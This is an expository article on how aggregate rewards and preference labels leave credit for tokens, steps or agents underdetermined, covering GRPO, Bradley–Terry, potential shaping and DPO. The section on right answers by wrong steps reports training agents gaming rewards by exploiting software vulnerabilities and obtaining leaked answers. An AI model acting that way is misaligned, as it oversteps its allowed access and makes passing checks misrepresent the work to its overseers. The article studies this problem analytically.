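# Underdetermined Credit When AI Training Supervises Only Aggregates

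## Labels for wholes and credit for parts

Credit assignment means working out what each part of a process contributed to its result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers now train large language models this way, and the score usually covers a whole piece of work, such as an answer thousands of words long or the joint output of a team of AI agents. Such a score, or a comparison between two whole answers, is an *aggregate label*. The things that might deserve credit for it (a word, a line of reasoning, a feature of the input, a message, an agent) are its *components*. An aggregate label often does not determine how much credit each component deserves, and more labels of the same kind do not always help.

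A very small case shows the difficulty. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a response has just two tokens, and a grader gives the response a score of 1. If that score is the sum of one number per token, all of these splits are possible:

| First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 |

The second token gets no credit in the top row, half the credit in the middle row, and negative credit in the bottom row. All three rows fit the label equally well, as does any other pair of the form (*x*, 1 − *x*). This family is the label's *equivalence class*, the set of all credit assignments that fit the given kind of data equally well. Credit is *identifiable* if unlimited data of that kind, together with the stated assumptions, rule out all but one assignment. If a token earns the same credit wherever it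 appears, labels on other responses can help. A score for the first token on its own would determine both numbers, but whether a larger collection of labels determines every token's credit depends on which combinations of tokens it contains.

### Where only a total is available

Language-model training is the most familiar setting. For a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program can check the final result and return pass or fail, which is an *outcome reward*. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that receives a single reward when its work ends, with the full reward assigned to the last token and zero to every earlier one. In the two-token case, this would be the split (0, 1). This is a recording convention, and nobody takes it to mean that the last token alone produced the result. Where no program can check the result, developers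 can collect *preference labels*, each recording that a person or another model judged one response better than another.

The same question comes up when someone analyses a finished model. Suppose a model that screens loan applications scores one applicant 0.8 and an average application 0.5. An auditor wants to know how much of the 0.3 difference came from the applicant's income and how much from the postcode, and has one number to divide between them. Unlike someone working only from old labels, the auditor can run the model again on any altered application.

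The remaining setting is teams of agents. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes training a main agent and its subagents together on research questions, with a team reward that depends only on the final answer. To credit the subagents, the method needs a separate judge, which assesses each subagent's report without access to the team's final response or the verdict on it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoided this problem in its model *Kimi K2.5* (2026) by training only the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work. It kept the subagents fixed partly because of what it calls "credit assignment ambiguity", meaning that a subagent may have done its job badly even when the final answer is correct, or well even when the answer is wrong.

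### Terms from reinforcement learning

One sum, 17 × 6, is enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

- A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each next action, given everything so far. After "17 × 6 =", a model's policy might put probability 0.8 on "102".
- A *reward* is a number attached to one step: 1 for the last token of a right answer, say, and 0 for every token before it.
- The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the whole sequence, here 0 + 0 + … + 1 = 1.
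- The *value* of a point in the sequence is the expected return from there on under a stated policy. If 60 of every 100 continuations of a half-written solution end in 102, its value is 0.6.
- The *advantage* of an action is the amount by which it raises that expectation. If the next line is "10 × 6 = 60", and 90 of every 100 continuations now succeed, the line has an advantage of 0.3.

Value and advantage depend on the policy as much as on the step. A stronger model might have finished the sum correctly from the same point 99 times in 100, in which case the same line would have had almost no advantage.

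Much current training uses a far coarser number that is also called the advantage. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at one problem, and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average. With two right answers out of four, the right ones get +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that every token in an attempt then receives that attempt's advantage. *Kimi K2.5* uses the same subtraction. The procedure picks up differences between tokens only over many attempts, because a line that appears mostly in right answers gains more often than it loses.

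Preference labels need one more piece of machinery to become scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recount, began as a model of matches between players. Give response A the score *R*(A) and response B the score *R*(B). The probability that a judge prefers A is then a logistic function of the difference:

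P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))

A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats this as important because it makes a reward model a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measurement. Preferences therefore leave credit less determined than scores do, since they fix neither the total nor how it is split between tokens.

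### Shares and contrasts

So far "credit" has covered two quantities. A *share* is a component's portion of a total, and the shares add up to that total. A *contrast* is the change in the outcome when a stated alternative replaces one component. The per-token numbers in the two-token example were shares. An advantage is a kind of contrast that compares the action taken with what the policy does on average.

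A label for a whole does not determine the credit for its parts. For example, two redundant workers, A and B, each search an archive for the same document. Either is sure to find it, and the team scores 1 if it has the document at the end.

| Who searches | Team's score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

A and B both search, and the team scores 1. Nothing distinguishes the two workers, so an even division gives each a share of ½, and the shares sum to 1. If an idle worker replaces A, B still finds the document and the score is still 1, so A's contrast is 0. By the same reasoning, B's contrast is also 0. If a manager concluded from these zeros that neither worker was needed and dismissed both, the score would fall to 0.

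Suppose instead that each worker held half of a password, so that the team scored only if both turned up. The even shares would still be ½ and ½, but each contrast would now be 1, and the contrasts would sum to 2. Equal shares are therefore compatible both with a worker who makes no difference to the score and with one the team cannot score without. The contrast also depends on the replacement. If the redundant worker A is compared with a saboteur who would have burned the archive, A's contrast is 1. Zhang's definition therefore requires a declared alternative action, the same starting state for both branches, and a fixed account of what happens afterwards, because changing any of these changes the contrast.

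Designers of agent teams often run into the redundant case. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) raises the question of whether a subagent was responsible for an orchestrator's success or the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. One successful run cannot settle this, because nobody ran the row of the table in which the orchestrator works alone.

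Shares and contrasts are also missing for different reasons. A contrast is a fact about what would have happened, and the direct way to find it, where the environment allows, is to return to the same point, substitute the alternative and run again. Reruns alone can't determine a share, because that also takes a rule for dividing credit. Someone who knows all four rows of the workers' table still needs such a rule to arrive at ½ and ½. The workers' symmetry justifies an equal split here, but if they differed, several rules would be defensible. Similarly, the loan auditor can run every altered application but must still choose a method of division.

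### Noise, wrong models and missing information

Three problems can look alike because each produces unreliable credit numbers. The first is noise. If the grader's scores for the two-token response scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 independent gradings has a standard error of 0.05, and the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.005. More data of the same kind fixes this problem. But the credit splits (1, 0) and (3, −2) fit the scores equally well after 10,000 gradings, just as they did after one.

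A wrong model fails in a different way, because its predictions can be wrong even when the data determine its parameters. An *additive model* treats a total as a sum of separate contributions with no interactions. When fitted by least squares to equal numbers of runs from the four rows of the archive table, with the score fixed at 0 when nobody works, it assigns exactly ⅔ to each worker. It then predicts ⅔ when one worker searches and 1⅓ when both do, although the true score is 1 in every case. More runs would not correct these predictions. The archive case requires a model with an interaction, whereas the two-token split requires either a different kind of data or an assumption from outside the data.

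When agents' written logs omit something that affected the outcome, Zhang calls the gaps identification failures, "not merely noisier labels". In practice, long runs have both identification failures and noise. Zhang roughly estimates that a pass/fail reward on a 100-turn run has a signal-to-noise ratio per action about 100 times worse than on a single-turn answer. Averaging over more runs helps with the noise.

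### How much work one label covers

A single total over *n* tokens leaves *n* − 1 numbers free, so longer outputs leave more undetermined. Zhang puts a model's written reasoning at around 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents, which alternate between writing and using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, typically take 10 to 100 or more turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 or more tokens. *Interlock* (2026) reports averages of 84,293 tokens, 27.6 turns and 42.1 tool calls across 32,370 agent runs, with one run in twenty above 171,000 tokens.

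Many of those tokens are not candidates for credit, because counts for agents often include text that the model only read, and a model may reread its own history at every turn. *GameLogicBench* (2026) reports written tokens separately. On its coding tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 52.5 turns and about 5.5 million tokens, of which it wrote 74,000. A single verdict would still leave 73,999 of the credits for those written tokens free to vary. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents between 4 and 18 hours for each engineering task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 211 million tokens per attempt, but that figure includes input tokens as well as output.

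Counting steps avoids the rereading problem, but the count depends heavily on the model. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the median run took 33 steps with GPT-6 Astra and 166 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. For teams, Kimi's announcement of K2.5 gives an upper limit of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Most of these figures come from tests rather than training, but training is also moving toward longer runs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) extended the maximum context in reinforcement learning to a million tokens.

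### Right answers by wrong steps

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend by means that people would accept. The worry is that an outcome reward also rewards whatever came before a right answer. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that had to compare the forces in two pairs of magnets from a picture. The model chose the correct option, but its reasoning took one pair to be attracting when the picture shows two south poles facing each other. A checker that compares only the chosen option gives this response full marks, and GRPO then credits every token of the mistaken derivation.

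Such cases occur regularly. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the false positives of a small model trained on outcomes into six recurring types, including the "miracle step", where the right result appears without reasoning that leads to it. *FAPO* (2025) reports that flawed solutions with right answers persist throughout training. Early on they speed up learning, because the model cannot yet produce sound solutions but can reach the answer by a shortcut. Later they may slow learning by reinforcing unreliable reasoning.

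Sometimes the step is unwanted, not just mistaken. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents frequently tried to game the reward during training. Some attempts involved exploiting recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or obtaining leaked answers from the services that supply software packages. The developers responded by tightening access controls. If such a run still passes the check, it gets the same label of 1 as an honest solution.

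Training can also penalize good steps. An agent that stops at turn 10 to ask permission, then fails at turn 60 for an unrelated reason, becomes slightly less likely to ask. Over many runs this effect should average out, because asking did not cause the failures. Stealing the answer does raise the pass rate, so averaging will not remove the credit it receives. Even an exact measurement of each step's contribution to passing would give the theft a high score. Identifying the theft as wrong requires information about the step itself, which the pass/fail label does not contain.

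## What a set of totals determines about the parts

Totals can reveal the credit of individual parts when the same parts turn up in different combinations. If each total is a plain sum, linear algebra gives an exact account of how much they reveal. Write the totals as

*y* = *Xw*

Each row of the table *X* is one example, such as a response or a team run, and each column is one component. Each entry is the number of times that component occurs in that example. The list *w* holds the unknown credit of each component, and *y* holds the observed totals. The equation assumes an additive model in which each component has the same credit wherever it appears.

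The *null space* of *X* contains every change to the credits that leaves all the totals unchanged. If two tokens always occur together, raising one token's credit by 1 and lowering the other's by 1 is such a change. The *row space* contains every combination of components that can be built by adding, subtracting and rescaling rows. A combination of credits is identifiable exactly when it lies in the row space.

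If a combination of credits can be built from the rows, the same arithmetic on the totals gives its value. Otherwise, some null-space change alters its value without changing any total, so two credit assignments fit the data equally well but give the combination different values. The number of credits left free is the number of columns minus the number of independent rows.

### Three components and two scores

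Suppose a grader has scored two responses built from components A, B and C.

| Response | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Subtracting the top row from the bottom row gives C = 2. The top row gives A + B = 3. But the columns for A and B are identical, so any credits of the form (*a*, 3 − *a*, 2) fit both scores.

Whether the data suffice therefore depends on what someone wants to know. A response with one A, one B and two Cs must score 7, although nobody has graded such a response. The score of AC, however, is *a* + 2, which could be anything. If the grader now gives 1 to a response containing A alone, then A = 1 and B = 2, so the values of all three parts are known. A score for AC would also determine them, but another thousand scores for AB would not.

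A comparison depends only on the gap between two totals, so its row is the difference between two rows of *X*. Suppose judges prefer ABC to AB 88% of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a lead of 2 points. The difference row is (0, 0, 1), so C = 2. A and B appear in both responses and cancel, so the comparison doesn't determine even their sum, which could be 3 or −300. Comparing AB with A alone would recover B = 2, but A would still be in every response, so its credit would remain undetermined. The same applies to a stock opening phrase that a model uses in every answer.

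A and B could also be two input features that rise and fall together, or two agents who always work on the same team. Null-space changes can move reward between the steps of a sequence, as in potential shaping.

### What a fit returns anyway

Fitting software usually returns one number per component even when infinitely many assignments fit. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared credits. For the two graded responses, it is A = 1.5, B = 1.5 and C = 2. Ridge regression minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of λ times the sum of squared credits. With λ = 0.01, it gives almost the same answer, 1.50, 1.50 and 1.98.

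If the true credits are 1, 2 and 2, the minimum-norm fit matches both scores but assigns the wrong credits to A and B. The error shows up only on a response that separates A from B, such as A alone, where the fit predicts 1.5 and the grader gives 1.

An even split depends on how the analyst sets up the table, so it is a less cautious reading of the data than it may look. Suppose A is a two-word phrase, and the analyst counts its words instead of its occurrences, so that A's entries are 2. The minimum-norm fit then gives each word 1.2 and B 0.6. The whole phrase gets a credit of 2.4, four times B's, although no score has changed. The split also depends on the starting credits. When the table counts occurrences, gradient descent changes A and B by the same amount at every step, so it ends at 1.5 and 1.5 if both start at zero, but at 2.5 and 0.5 if A starts at 2 and B at 0.

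The same ambiguity affects a method for learning from delayed rewards. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, trained a network to predict each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier states, plus a term for the current state. When the agent reached a state, it received that state's learned contribution as an extra reward. In one task, the agent could pick up a key, then spent 60 steps in a room of apples worth 1 point each, then reached a door that opened only with the key and was worth 5 points. The learned contribution spiked when the agent took the key and stayed near zero among the apples. Agents learned to fetch the key consistently only when they received the extra reward.

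The key worked well as a target because picking it up was the event that predicted the door's reward. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that when several earlier states predict the same reward, which of them gets the credit is "unconstrained". If the agent crossed one particular tile before every key pickup and at no other time, any part of the key's credit could go to the tile instead. As a possible remedy, they suggest fitting in stages, so that the earliest state accounts for as much of the reward as it can and the next state accounts for what remains. If A always comes before B and their joint reward is 3, this gives A all 3 and B nothing. Fitting in the opposite order gives the reverse, so staging produces a unique answer, but one that depends on the order of fitting.

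### Parts that almost always occur together

In a large dataset, two columns are rarely identical, but they are often nearly so. If the scores carry independent noise with variance σ², the least-squares estimate of component *j* has variance

Var(*ŵⱼ*) = σ² / (*Sⱼ* (1 − *Rⱼ*²))

where *Sⱼ* is the sum of the squared entries in column *j*, and *Rⱼ*² is the fraction of that sum which the best weighted combination of the other columns reproduces. With identical columns *Rⱼ*² is 1 and the variance is infinite.

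Suppose 1,000 responses all contain A, 990 of them also contain B, and the grader's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then *S* for A is 1,000 and *R*² is 0.99, so the standard error of A's credit is 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. The standard error of A + B is about 0.016, ten times smaller, because only the ten responses without B distinguish A's credit from B's. A's credit is formally identifiable, but reducing its standard error to 0.016 would take 100,000 responses with the same mix, or 1,000 responses containing A alone.

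A ridge penalty hides this weakness. Suppose the true credits are 1 for A and 2 for B, there is no noise, and λ = 10, which is small compared with 1,000 responses. The fit gives 1.33 for A and 1.66 for B. Their sum is within 1% of the truth, but the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.33. A test on fresh responses with the same mix would barely reveal the error, because 99% of them contain both components.

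### Labels that are not sums

Many aggregate labels are comparisons or logical combinations, for which there is no table *X* to inspect. *Learning from Aggregate Observations* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea of an equivalence class to these cases. A group contains *K* items, each with visible features and a hidden target *Z*, and the learner sees only a label *Y* = *T*(*Z*₁, …, *Z_K*). The function *T* might be a mean or a comparison of which of two targets is larger. A model with parameters *W* assigns a probability to every possible label, and ℓ(*W*) is the expected logarithm of the probability it assigns to the label that occurs.

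Two settings *W* and *W*′ are equivalent if ℓ(*W*) = ℓ(*W*′). Write [*W*₀] for the set of settings equivalent to the true one. An estimator is *consistent up to an equivalence relation* if its distance from the nearest member of [*W*₀] tends to zero, in probability, as the data grow. Ordinary consistency is the special case in which [*W*₀] has a single member. Zhang and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood is consistent up to this equivalence relation under mild conditions. With unlimited data, the learner will therefore reach the right class, but the theorem does not determine where in the class it ends up.

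Group means are enough to identify the model completely if the noise is Gaussian with constant variance and the items are independent. In an experiment with groups of four, a boosted-tree model trained on group means from a power-plant dataset had a mean squared error of 12.8 on individual items. The error was 11.8 when the model was trained on individual labels, and 170 when each group's mean was used as the label for every item in the group.

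Labels that record only which of two values is larger determine the model's predictions except for a constant added to all of them. A + B was undetermined above for the same reason. On the power-plant data, the error variance, which ignores any constant shift, was 26.1. A known average or a few individual values would determine the constant.

Comparisons between categories can leave more undetermined. At best, they don't determine the names of the classes, so a model may sort every image correctly and still label the sevens as ones. At worst, they provide no information. Suppose each item belongs to one of three classes, with probabilities ⅓ − *W*, ⅓ and ⅓ + *W*, and the label records whether the first of three items shares a class with the second but not with the third. Zhang and colleagues show that the probability of a "yes" is 2/9 for every value of *W*, so no number of such labels helps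 to estimate *W*.

How much a label reveals about the digits also depends on how it is calculated. Upreti and Belle (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Weak Supervision*, compare three ways of labelling a pair of handwritten digits: their sum, their product, and their bitwise XOR, which writes both digits in binary and marks the positions where they differ. With XOR, a classifier could swap 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. This flips the last binary position of both digits, so the flips cancel and every label is right although every digit is wrong. With products, 19 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits have the label 0, and if one digit is 0, the label is the same whatever the other digit is. Sums avoid both problems, because changing one digit always changes the sum, and each pair of equal digits has a different sum. Since a correct label can come from wrong digits, Upreti and Belle measure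 accuracy on labels and digits separately.

### How the groups were formed

Mean labels determine the individual values in the theorem above, but the score of AB does not determine A and B, because the groups were formed differently. Let Δ be a candidate model's error on an item, and take groups of two. A candidate that matches every group's expected mean must satisfy E[(Δ₁ + Δ₂)²] = 0. If the items are independent draws from the same source, the left side equals 2E[Δ²] + 2(E[Δ])². Neither term can be negative, so both must be zero and the candidate is right about almost every item. In a fixed pair, Δ₁ = −Δ₂ also satisfies the condition, however large the two errors are. If As and Bs were paired at random, AA would eventually occur, and its total would determine A.

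Even when groups are random, learning from their totals can require more examples. In *learning from label proportions*, the learner sees only the fraction of positive cases in each "bag" of examples, as when an advertising platform reports how many people in a group bought something but not which ones. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick et al., 2025) shows that for squared error and random bags, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the bag size, up to logarithmic factors. When the true rule is among the candidates, no method can improve on this growth. Bags of 64 require roughly 64 times as many examples as individual labels would, but about the same number of labels, since each bag has only one.

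Real bags are seldom random. Voters counted together live in the same region, and blood cells counted together come from the same patient. In *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of random bags and assume only that, given the items in a bag, their labels are independent. They use the spread of the counts as well as the average. If many bags each hold the same two kinds of item, the average count of positives is the same whether the items' probabilities of being positive are 0.9 and 0.1 or both 0.5. But both items are positive in 9% of bags in the first case and 25% in the second. In the first case, the spread therefore rules out the even split that a minimum-norm fit would favour, but it does not show which item has the probability of 0.9.

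Ma and colleagues prove that matching more such statistics never enlarges the set of classifiers that fit and may shrink it, but they do not guarantee that only the true one will remain. In their blood-cell experiment, with most bags grouped by patient, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) across cell types was 29.1% when they matched averages alone, and 51.8%, 66.4% and 69.8% when they matched three, five and eight orders of statistics. These figures are somewhat inflated because the experimenters picked each run's best checkpoint by its test score. The method also needs parts whose outcomes vary independently, so it has no spread to use if AB scores exactly 3 every time.

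Structure in the bags can improve accuracy. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, with 128 images to a bag, one method reached 75.2% accuracy with bags built by clustering and 66.7% with bags built at random. Clustering probably helps because the total for a bag of mostly cats nearly determines the label of each image in it. Learning is harder when bags repeat the same mixture of classes.

### Knowledge that rules out some of the fits

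Facts about the parts can settle what the totals leave undetermined. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study systems in which a neural network recognises symbols and explicit rules constrain them. One of their examples uses images of the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The network receives the images and the totals, and must learn which digit each kind of image shows.

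As a linear system, this has five unknowns and four independent rows. The values of 0 and 1 are fixed, but the other three can be (2 + *t*, 3 − *t*, 4 − *t*) for any *t*. Requiring whole digits from 0 to 4 leaves (2, 3, 4), (3, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 2). Also requiring a different digit for each of the five kinds of image leaves only (2, 3, 4). The two requirements make up for the missing fifth row, provided that they are true.

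Checking whether such knowledge suffices can be much harder than checking a row space, which a computer does by routine elimination. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a general set of rules allows only the intended assignment is coNP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. A quick test is to swap two digits throughout a valid assignment and see whether the rules still hold. If they do, the answer is not unique, but it may not be unique even if they fail, because rearranging three or more digits may still satisfy the rules.

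When totals leave the parts undetermined, predictions don't suffer until someone uses the parts in a new way. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network trained only on the decision to stop may activate its "red light" signal for both pedestrians and red lights, and every decision will still be correct. Suppose the designers then add a rule that in an emergency the car may go if no pedestrian is in the road. In an emergency, the car will then mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

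## Token rewards learned from preferences between whole responses

So far each component has had the same credit wherever it appeared. That suits items on a bill better than words in a text, since "not" can correct one sentence and ruin another. Models of token rewards therefore usually let a token's reward depend on everything before it. Write *r*(*s*, *a*) for the reward of adding token *a* to the prefix *s*, which consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. The total for a response *y* is the sum of these rewards:

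*R*(*y*) = *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *r*(*sₙ*, *aₙ*)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their total token rewards. Moving 5 points of reward from the last token to the first in every response therefore doesn't change any preference probability.

Take a language with two tokens, A and B, in which every response is two tokens long, and suppose that the true totals are these:

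| Response | Total *R* | exp(*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.386 | 4 |
| AB | 0.693 | 2 |
| BA | 0 | 1 |
| BB | 0 | 1 |

The last column gives the preferences directly, because the Bradley–Terry probability that a response is preferred equals its exp(*R*(*y*)) divided by the sum of exp(*R*) for the two responses. AA beats AB in 4 comparisons out of 6 and beats BA in 4 out of 5.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

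In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of a reward function each kind of data can determine. They treat a data source as a function *f* that turns a reward function into observations, such as exact totals or the probability of each preference. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish *R*₁ from *R*₂. They call the resulting division of all reward functions into equivalence classes the source's *invariance partition*.

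They describe the uses of a reward function in the same way. Let *g* be what someone wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy. The data's ambiguity doesn't affect *g* if *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) always implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂). A data source can be enough to determine the best policy but not each token's reward, because many reward functions share a best policy. Anything computed from the data alone is at least as ambiguous as the data, so a better algorithm can't recover information that the comparisons leave out.

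The theorems rely on *potential shaping*, an operation that Skalse and colleagues credit to Andrew Ng and colleagues, who proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. Choose a function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for any state in which the sequence has ended. Then change the reward for the step from *s* to *s*′ to

*r*′ = *r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. Each state's number comes in when the sequence enters the state and goes out when it leaves, so the total for a whole sequence changes only by −Φ(start). Shaping is *k-initial* if Φ has the same value *k* at every starting state.

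Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, a γ below 1 and sequences that run forever. In their results table, a *complete sequence* is any possible sequence from a starting state, and a *fragment* is any possible finite run of steps, wherever it begins. An *impossible* step is one the environment never allows, and an *unreachable* step is one no complete sequence contains. "Noisy" means judges err at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

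| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Exact totals of complete sequences | Exactly: 0-initial shaping; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Exactly: *k*-initial shaping for any *k*; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Exactly: rewards of impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete sequences | At least: *k*-initial shaping; multiplying all rewards by a positive constant; rewards of unreachable steps |
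| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least: multiplying by a positive constant; rewards of impossible steps. At most: any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero; rewards of impossible steps. Some environments reach each limit |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over complete sequences, by expected total | Exactly: *k*-initial shaping; multiplying by a positive constant; rewards of unreachable steps |

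Preference training most resembles noisy comparisons of complete sequences. Exact totals would add only the value of the constant *k*, so scoring every response precisely leaves the token rewards almost as underdetermined as just choosing the better of two responses.

A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more about the responses' total rewards than one who doesn't. Perfect judgements of the four responses would show only that AA comes first, AB second, and BA and BB tie for last. Totals of 100, 1, 0 and 0 would fit that order as well as the true totals do. If the judge errs more often when two totals are close, the error rate also shows how far apart they are. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise carry no such information.

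Noisy comparisons of fragments would determine each step's reward, because a fragment can be a single step, or empty. If a judge preferred an opening step A to an empty fragment 60% of the time, A's reward would be log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. But the theorem assumes that the judge counts only the reward inside the fragment. A person who sees the first half of a proof will probably judge it by whether the proof is going to work. They would be judging the prefix's value, so their comparisons would determine something other than the reward.

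### Why a language model's token rewards are so free

Each token a language model adds makes a longer prefix, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. The responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the complete responses at the leaves. The theorems above don't directly cover this case, because the sequences end and developers usually apply no discount, but the tree structure allows a short proof instead.

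Suppose two token-reward functions, *r* and *r*′, give all responses to a prompt the same totals up to a constant *c*. Let *D*(*s*) be the accumulated difference, the sum of *r*′ − *r* over the tokens from the prompt to *s*. Only one route leads to *s*, so *D*(*s*) is a single number. Write *sa* for the prefix after adding token *a*. The extra token contributes its own difference, so

*r*′(*s*, *a*) − *r*(*s*, *a*) = *D*(*sa*) − *D*(*s*)

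*D* is 0 at the prompt and *c* at every complete response. The function Φ(*s*) = *D*(*s*) − *c* is therefore zero at every complete response, as the definition of shaping requires, and subtracting the constant leaves the right-hand side unchanged. So the two reward functions differ by potential shaping with γ = 1, and Φ(prompt) = −*c*. If *c* is 0, the two functions are *return-equivalent*, meaning that each complete response gets the same total from both.

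Conversely, any choice of Φ for the unfinished prefixes leaves every comparison between responses to that prompt unchanged, so each unfinished prefix adds one free number. The two-token language has 6 token rewards, two for the opening token and four for the token after it. Knowing all 4 response totals leaves 2 numbers free, Φ(A) and Φ(B). If only comparisons are known, Φ(prompt) is also free, for a total of 3.

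For example, start with all the reward on the last token and then set Φ(A) = 1:

| Reward function | Opening A | A after A | B after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reward on the last token | 0 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| After shaping with Φ(A) = 1 | 1 | 0.386 | −0.307 |

B after A now looks harmful, although AB is the second-best response and no total has changed.

Scoring more responses doesn't help determine the token credits, although a score for A alone was enough to separate A from B when each component had a fixed credit. A response of *n* tokens passes through *n* − 1 unfinished prefixes after the prompt, and each prefix still has a free number even if a grader has scored every possible response. The credits along that response can therefore be any *n* numbers with the right sum, as long as the rewards on the branches that leave it compensate.

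A real reward model computes the rewards of all prefixes with one set of weights, so it cannot vary each reward separately. This may narrow the choice of rewards, but the narrowing comes from the network's design and not from the judges' preferences.

People normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so every prompt also has its own free constant. The theorem for noisy comparisons has a single *k* because it allows comparisons between sequences with different starting states. Without such comparisons, a response that scores 3 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 2 on another.

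### Direct preference optimization and its token score

Developers used to fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the two stages. Its derivation begins with a policy π that maximises the expected total minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π_ref. The reference is usually the model as it was before preference training, the divergence measures how far π has moved away from it, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective is

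π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to 1. Solving for the total gives

*R*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*

All responses to a prompt share the same *Z*, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one response's reward from another's. The language model can therefore serve as its own reward model. Training adjusts π until the difference in β log(π/π_ref) between two responses matches the preferences.

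The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so this log ratio is a sum of one term per token:

score(*s*, *a*) = β log(π(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*))

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) proposed interpreting these terms as token-level credit. They proved that every class of token rewards that imply the same preferences contains one of this form. The probability of a prefix shows what that reward measures.

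The best policy writes prefix *s* with a probability equal to the sum of π\* over all responses that begin with *s*. By the formula for π\*, this is π_ref(*s*) times the average of exp(*R*/β) over the reference's own completions of *s*, divided by *Z*. Define

*V*(*s*) = β log E_ref[exp(*R*/β) | *s*]

Then π\*(*s*)/π_ref(*s*) = exp(*V*(*s*)/β)/*Z*. The ratio for one token is the ratio for the longer prefix divided by the ratio for the shorter one. *Z* cancels again, which leaves

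score(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*sa*) − *V*(*s*)

The value *V*(*s*) is close to the average total that the reference would reach from *s* when β is large, and close to the best total it could reach when β is small. At a complete response *V* equals *R*, so the scores along a response *y* sum to *R*(*y*) − *V*(prompt).

Rafailov and colleagues write the score as *r*(*s*, *a*) plus the change in a value function, which makes it a potential shaping of *r*. But the value function also depends on *r*, and every *r* in the class leads to the same scores. Even if the judges had particular token rewards in mind, we could not tell which ones from the best policy.

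Something must nevertheless settle the free numbers, since the scores are unique. The trained policy's probabilities must sum to 1 at every prefix, and therefore

Σₐ π_ref(*a* | *s*) exp(score(*s*, *a*)/β) = 1

There is one such equation for each unfinished prefix, which matches the number of values the preferences leave free. In the two-token language, the preferences give three independent differences between totals, and the three unfinished prefixes (the prompt, A and B) give one equation each, which is enough to determine the six scores. These equations come from defining the score as a log ratio, not from any judge's opinion, so the DPO score is a convention for choosing one member of the class.

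### The same preferences under two references

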